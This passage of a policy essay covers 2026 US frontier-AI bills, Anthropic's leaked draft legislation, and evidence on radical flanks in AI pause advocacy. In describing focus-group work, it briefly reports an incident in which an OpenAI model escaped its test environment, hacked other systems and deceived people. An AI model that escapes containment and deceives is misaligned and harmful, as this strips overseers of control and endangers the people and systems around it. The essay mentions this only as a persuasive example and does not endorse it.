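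According to a California Assembly analysis, other amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and cities lost the power to regulate frontier models (the most advanced ones). The maximum fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer.

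Encode and two other advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 anyway, and unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. Trade groups opposed it. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not the federal government acted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the tests in SB 1047 had seemed too rigid, and praised SB 53 for treating small companies differently. The contrast is weak because the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 already exempted most small companies.

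So far, California's weak law does not seem to have blocked stronger ones. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and in 2026 Illinois passed one that brought back the audits California had dropped. Massachusetts senators have proposed outside evaluations every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This is some evidence against regulation fatigue, though AI also became much more alarming over the same period, which may have pushed legislators to go further.

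### The House trades state laws for federal ones

The main dispute in Washington has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 attempt to ban most state AI laws. That ban would have put essentially nothing in their place, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary by a lawyer at the research group LawAI. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would replace state laws with federal ones. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April, had persuaded her to take part.

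The federal half of the bargain was substantial. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, as in California, but could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would get $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and set minimum standards for their work. Bullock thinks this oversight of auditors is the draft's best feature. Under the Illinois law, companies hire and pay their auditors and the state cannot write detailed rules, so he expects auditors to compete to cause companies the least trouble.

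In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking among those that would be preempted. The draft would also have preempted the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It defined development to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release, so it would probably have preempted a state-ordered pause in training as well.

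Safety groups objected mainly to this clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake," and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed accepting preemption in return. Industry and labor groups also disliked the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

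Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought Congress should not pass it as written. No earlier federal law had used the phrase "specifically regulating," so nobody knew how widely courts would apply it. He expected most of the AI safety community to support the bill or stay neutral if the clause clearly replaced the three state safety laws with federal equivalents and affected nothing else.

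Obernolte and Trahan moved towards those terms. On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The preemption clause now covered laws on frontier AI and exempted child safety, among other subjects. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the changes and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

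The critics had won a narrower clause, but it no longer expired after three years. Whether that was a good trade depends on the federal rules, because a permanent bar on state laws does much less harm if a federal agency can tighten its own rules as AI improves than if only Congress can.

The episode suggests that refusing a deal works best when the people refusing it say what would change their minds. It also fits the pattern of earlier preemption laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these have typically been bipartisan, and that Congress seldom overrides state laws without a federal replacement. The best time for a deal seems to be after conflicting state laws begin to multiply but before they become entrenched. With safety laws in three states and more on the way, 2026 looked like such a time.

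### The Senate talks stall

Senate negotiators went further in one respect. In September they discussed a draft that would have put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. That month Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns about the talks, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

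By the end of September the talks had stalled. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, both said the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October Cantwell published a separate framework that included a federal role in testing models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

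By early December neither chamber had passed a frontier AI safety bill. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that members of the new Congress have shown interest in tougher rules, but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono welcomes this as an opportunity for modest regulation.

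Because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, the strongest federal bill that can become law for now is roughly the strongest one President Trump would sign, however well advocates bargain with legislators. That makes the states more valuable to anyone who wants strict rules soon. Arnold and Amdur (2026) disagree, arguing in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress must act quickly because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

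### The Anthropic draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under its terms, officials could stop the release or use of a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

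The Commerce Department could get a model blocked only by going before a federal judge with a detailed case of its own, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Independent evaluators would assess the companies and their models. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. The companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

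The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

Hashim objected mainly that the draft was weaker than a bill legislators had introduced in July, before a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems made the subject far more urgent. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He noted that it did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model alone, and thought it would probably make court orders against models harder to get than they are now. Bullock repeated his warning that unlicensed auditors would compete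 to be lenient.

The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules once the state laws were gone. Purser said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time." But Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good rules on company security, as well as ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

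The draft did not fully match Amodei's public position. In a June essay, he had called for binding rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical testing of frontier models. The draft required testing, but the aviation agency also writes its own standards and can ground an aircraft without first winning a lawsuit.

Anthropic at first defended its draft bill. A spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then wrote a long reply to critics, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in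 bill form, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to become law.

Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. But some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a law unless it constrained regulation, so a bill that ignored them might fail. He promised to revise the preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough," and to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model.

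This was a real concession, because the leaked wording would have overridden state rules on outside evaluation such as those proposed in Massachusetts, over which Anthropic had disagreed with Google and OpenAI.

Cimino's defence of the blocking threshold was weaker. He said the draft took it directly from California law, and the figures do match. But California uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for, and requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material." The Anthropic draft would use them to define what the government must prove before it can block anything, and would require the risk to be imminent. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

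The case for involving a judge is better. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 from the public, and Bullock, who did not defend the leaked draft, thought the lack of due process was a serious problem. Anthropic and its competitors have good reason to want a hearing. Cimino compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace hazards. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, replied that under workplace safety law officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer first. He wants the government to be able to stop a model immediately and argue in court afterwards.

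Mowshowitz's broader objection was that people who circulate a bill show what they would settle for, so a weak draft from the company best known for safety could become everyone else's starting point in bargaining. Cimino answered that the draft was only a translation of ideas, but the problem remains because legislators were using it to learn what Anthropic wanted.

Amodei went further than Cimino on December 7. He said that some congressional offices had asked to see the company's framework in legislative language, but that the team had done more than it was meant to. He admitted errors in how this was handled. He had never read the text and did not consider it quite a formal bill, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). In seven weeks the company had gone from endorsing the draft's policies to disowning part of the work.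 Amodei's own latest proposals to Congress had been received coldly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Some of the terms resemble those of the 1997 tobacco deal.

| | Tobacco deal, 1997 | Anthropic draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated | Cigarette companies, state attorneys general, plaintiffs' lawyers and one health advocate, in secret | One company and a few congressional offices, in confidence |
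| What the industry offered | Payments, advertising limits, FDA regulation | Outside evaluations, security rules, a way to block models |
| What it asked for | Limits on lawsuits | Limits on state laws |
| Limits on the regulator | Trial-like hearings, no nicotine ban for 12 years | Must convince a court, cannot set standards |
| Victims' right to sue | Reduced | Kept under state law, according to Cimino |
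| What the industry feared | Lawsuits by states and smokers | State laws and sudden federal orders |

The two texts were most alike in how they limited the regulator. Each gave an agency a formal power but made it hard to use, and in both cases even people who wanted a deal asked to change that part.

The comparison also fails because the states' lawsuits gave health groups a threat that did not depend on Congress. AI companies face no comparable threat over catastrophic risk, since the catastrophe has not happened. Another difference is that the companies' draft did not include immunity, so an advocate who refuses on principle to trade away victims' rights could accept it, and would need other grounds to object.

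The cigarette companies' consent also mattered more. They offered to give up advertising that the First Amendment might have protected, whereas Congress can probably require most AI testing without the companies' agreement. The big cigarette companies also made their offer together. Anthropic spoke only for itself, so a concession to it might not have won the support of OpenAI or Google, or of their allies in Congress.

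The 1965 cigarette labeling act, which the industry sought in order to head off a stricter agency, is a better precedent. The Anthropic draft requires much more of companies than the 1965 act did, but it also combines a fixed federal rule with a ban on stricter state ones. Unlike the 1965 act, it has no expiry date.

### Did pause advocates change the terms?

There is little evidence that pause advocates shaped any of these texts. The sponsors of SB 53 were policy groups that do not demand a pause. When the FRONTIER Act replaced the June draft, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in a statement released by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. That phrase could include PauseAI, but the changes were the ones that Bullock, AVERI and Americans for Responsible Innovation had publicly requested. The critics who got Anthropic to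 promise a revision were also mostly lawyers and policy writers, who objected to particular clauses.

Events probably had more influence than any group. Trahan said Mythos led her to negotiate, and Hashim thinks the summer's incidents and warnings from AI company employees made stronger bills possible.

All of the proposals also omit the pause movement's central demand, a halt to training more powerful models. The blocking powers in the Senate and Anthropic drafts are aimed at individual models already found dangerous.

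The proposal closest to a pause during the negotiations came from Amodei, whose essay argued that companies must pace frontier AI development. Cimino said the essay's ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. Pause advocates had been asking for something similar for more than three years and may have influenced the essay, but Amodei also had plenty of evidence from Anthropic's own models that could have led him to the same view.

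## Does the evidence on radical flanks apply to AI pause advocacy?

Pause advocates have had little visible influence on the text of AI bills, but a radical flank may help indirectly, by making moderate groups look reasonable or giving companies a worse outcome to fear. No published experiment seems to have tested this with AI groups. The evidence comes from other movements, and it applies only where AI advocacy meets the conditions under which radical flanks helped those movements.

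### Demands and tactics

The clearest laboratory result is that moderates gain from a flank's radical tactics but hardly at all from its radical demands. This result applies much better to Stop AI, which blocks office doors, than to PauseAI, which makes a radical demand by lawful means. It applies only loosely even to Stop AI, because the invented flank in the American climate experiment was violent, and people sitting in a doorway contrast less sharply with moderates.

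One version of each experiment by Simpson and colleagues did describe a group like PauseAI, with an extreme demand and peaceful methods. In the climate experiment, people who read that version rated their support for the moderate group at 70.19 out of 100, compared with 68.44 among people who first read about a group with a moderate demand and moderate methods. In the animal rights experiment, the figures were 5.12 and 4.90 on a seven-point scale. Both differences are in the direction pause advocates would hope for, but either could easily be due to chance. They average about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly two thirds of the effect of radical tactics. A lawful group with an extreme demand might therefore help moderates a little, but the experiments were too small to tell.

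This assumes that people see the demand as extreme, and for an AI pause that is doubtful.

### A public that already worries

In a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one by June 2026. In a September poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

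Some polls find majority support for something close to what pause advocates want. Over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% of voters support a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, is that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. Roser warns that small changes in wording can change answers a lot. Most Americans clearly want AI development to slow down, but how many want it to stop seems to depend on how the pollster asks.

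If most people find a pause sensible, only officials and companies would see PauseAI as a radical flank. The public would see little contrast between PauseAI and a group that wants mandatory testing, so a positive flank effect on public support would be less likely.

Most people already think AI is dangerous, so a blockade that draws attention to the danger also has less to add. It could still make the subject a higher priority for them or prompt them to write letters, and there is plenty of room for both. In a discussion of PauseAI's appeal for support, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an Australian volunteer recalls that a single letter from a supporter in Tasmania was enough to get the offer of a meeting with a member of parliament. But to recruit letter-writers, a movement has to look like something an ordinary person would join.

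### Telling the groups apart

Moderates benefit from contrast with radicals only if people know they are separate groups. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026), a Fortune article on the attack on Sam Altman's home, introduced the organizations as "two anti-AI groups with similar names." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman it was easy to conflate the groups that raise concerns about AI. Few people know much about any of these groups, and Simpson and colleagues suggest that people with little information may infer one group's tactics from another's.

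PauseAI has already lost a potential donor because it shares a name with PauseAI US. In the discussion of PauseAI's appeal, a commenter who objected to personal attacks on social media by the head of PauseAI US said they would not donate to PauseAI either while it kept the same name. Another commenter thought that whatever one organization did would reflect on the other unless one of them changed its name. These are two people's opinions, but both are insiders who know the organizations are separate, and outsiders are unlikely to distinguish them more carefully.

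Holly Elmore of PauseAI US expects the confusion to fade as the public learns more about AI. That is plausible, since most Britons could probably tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil by 2022. For now, a positive flank effect is less likely because the groups are new.

AI moderates do better at distancing themselves from radicals, which in the Austrian experiment determined whether moderates gained at all. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked out" Stop AI's founders. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) condemned the attack as "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened.

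But FLI is also PauseAI's largest single funder, so it cannot plausibly distance itself from PauseAI and presumably does not want to. Condemning a firebomb is much easier than criticizing an ally's blockade or slogan. PauseAI itself is therefore the group best placed to benefit, since it looks moderate compared with Stop AI. Policy groups such as Encode could also benefit, but only among people who have heard of them.

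### Violence and threats

The attack showed how quickly opponents can link moderates to violence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The label "doomers" covers university researchers as well as hunger strikers. If the public accepts the link, any positive flank effect could disappear or reverse.

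PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) complains that online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist." He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events, and its moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message. Stop AI says he also joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

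PauseAI argues that peaceful movements prevent violence because frightened people would otherwise act alone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. The suspect's history doesn't settle the question. He had access to a lawful campaign for two years and took no part in it, but nobody there seems to have encouraged him.

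Moderates face this danger whoever is right. The Inquirer also cites a Princeton project that counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centers. The people responsible may never have heard of PauseAI, but every new case gives opponents another chance to link the group to violence. Violence seems to have done other movements more harm than good, and nothing about AI suggests an exception. The attack did not visibly reduce public worry about AI, which was high in polls taken months later, but those polls don't measure what people think of the activists.

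### What the flank studies did not test

Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, so a small number of protesters can put pressure on all of them, as the Rainforest Action Network did on Staples. But Staples could change its paper suppliers on its own, while an AI company that stopped alone would leave the work to its rivals. Protest is therefore more likely to win something that one company can grant, such as outside testing, than a pause. If so, the radical flank would mostly help pragmatists.

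**Officials and experts as the audience.** Nearly all the experiments studied members of the public, but a bill's fate depends on a few hundred legislators, their staff and the experts they trust. The best guide to how officials respond is the study of hydroelectric licensing, which suggests that a radical flank helps when officials have wide discretion. American officials have shown that they have such discretion over AI models. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because of competition with China. Officials who agree with him have little reason to placate protesters, so for now a positive effect is less likely in Washington and perhaps more likely in the states.

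The moderates in the climate movement were environmental groups, but in AI they include employees of the AI companies and sometimes a company itself. If a blockade makes Anthropic look moderate, the radical flank has helped the company it was protesting against. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This makes pause advocates sound less extreme, but it also lets companies take some of the credit that might have gone to independent moderates.

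**A short time horizon.** Experiments measure effects within minutes, while the gains historians describe mostly took years. Many pause advocates think they have only a few years, so they can't rely on slow changes such as the one that followed the divestment campaign. They are left with the quick effect on opinion, which is small, and the quick effect of violence, which is probably harmful.

**Party polarization.** Simpson and colleagues found the same effect among Republicans and Democrats, but the groups in their experiments were invented, and neither party had said anything about them. Concern about AI is still bipartisan, but a gap has opened. In Roser's comparison, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The parties are competing for undecided voters, since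 39% of adults trust neither party on AI.

Because Trump can veto a federal law, losing Republicans would hurt the movement more than keener Democrats could help it. Two progressives sponsor the main pause bill, and much of the movement's recent protest has had progressive partners. A flank associated with the left could please its own side while making a law harder to pass. This untested feature should worry pause advocates most.

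### Focus groups on AI risk

The closest evidence on AI itself comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026, in which separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women rated messages about AI as they listened. In July, the groups heard the argument that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

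The August script replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that risks which had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

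This evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups were not random samples, the August script changed in other ways too, and the researchers were looking for messages that worked. Nobody in either round heard about protesters, so the sessions did not test a flank effect. But Americans are worried about AI and had still missed the event that worried these participants most. A protest that draws attention to a real incident might therefore persuade more people than one that repeats warnings about AI.

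Both camps can use the rest of the findings. In July, participants supported six specific measures, including government testing, incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. None of the six was a pause. Conservatives liked specific rules better than "more regulation," which suits pragmatists. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to race ahead, and most of them favored a binding international agreement, which pause advocates also want.

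### Europe's pause on modified crops

Europe's protests against genetically modified crops are the closest precedent for a successful pause. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Activists destroyed test fields, partly to make the trials too expensive, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Meanwhile, Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop modified ingredients, and the major chains did so. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new modified crops, and the European Union approved none until after 2002.

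The protests against genetically modified food were often small, but they beat a rich and well-connected industry. Their success doesn't fit the Austrian experiment well, because the activists who destroyed crops kept their ties to mainstream groups and the movement still won. Perhaps the public didn't mind the destruction much, since courts acquitted many of the activists. It is also hard to say how much the radicals contributed, because opposition grew after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though neither involved modified food. As in the focus groups, events may have changed opinion more than activists did.

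The comparison between AI and modified crops is weakest when it comes to how the crop protesters won. Shoppers gave up very little by avoiding modified food, while many people use AI every day. A few national governments could hold up crop approvals for all of Europe, but no group of American states has that power over AI training, because developers could move. The protesters also had Green parties in several governments. Pause advocates had almost no political allies in 2023 and now have sponsors for a bill, but those sponsors have much less power than a party in government. Some governments also think AI could decide the balance of military power, which none thought about modified maize.

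### The missing experiment

A fairly inexpensive survey experiment could settle some of this. Every participant would read the same description of a moderate AI group that lobbies for mandatory testing, then rate their support for it. Most would first read about a second group, which would vary between participants.

| Version | The other group | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 820 |
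| Second moderate group | Lobbies for testing | 1,900 |
| Radical demand | Lobbies for a worldwide pause | 1,900 |
| Radical tactics | Blocks a company's doors to demand testing | 820 |
| Both | Blocks the doors to demand a pause | 820 |
| Both, with distancing | The same, and the moderates publicly criticize the blockade | 820 |

The group sizes are based on Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, where radical tactics had an effect of d = 0.14. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people per group, or about 820. The possible effect of a radical demand is smaller, at about 0.09, so detecting it requires about 1,900 people in each of the two groups being compared. With 820 per group, the chance of detecting it would be about 45%. The total is 7,080 participants, fewer than in the French climate experiment.

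The "alone" version matters because the American experiments lacked one. Researchers should also question the same people again a month later, when they may have forgotten which group did what. Researchers should ask participants about their support for testing and for a pause, and offer them a link to write to their representative, since actions are better evidence of support than survey answers.

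The camps should agree beforehand on how to read the results:

- If the radical demand beats the second moderate group, PauseAI's lawful approach helps moderates, and the purists' claim that asking for more makes less look reasonable has some support.
- If only the blockades help, the result supports Stop AI's tactics, and PauseAI cannot claim the benefit.
- If blockades help only when moderates criticize them, pragmatists are right to denounce radicals in public, even though they gain from them.
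- If the blockade versions fall below the moderate group alone, or reduce support for testing, pragmatists are right that radicals are a burden.
- If the differences are all too small to detect, neither camp should use the flank effect as an argument.

On present evidence, the most likely result is a small gain when moderates distance themselves from radicals, and no detectable gain from the radical demand. That result would help a policy group decide how to talk about Stop AI, but not whether to accept a preemption clause.

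The experiment would also leave out officials, the audience that matters most for legislation. A similar survey of legislators' staff would be worth running, but with 300 participants split between two versions, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice the effect in the American experiments, so the survey could rule out a large change in how officials see moderates, but not a modest one.
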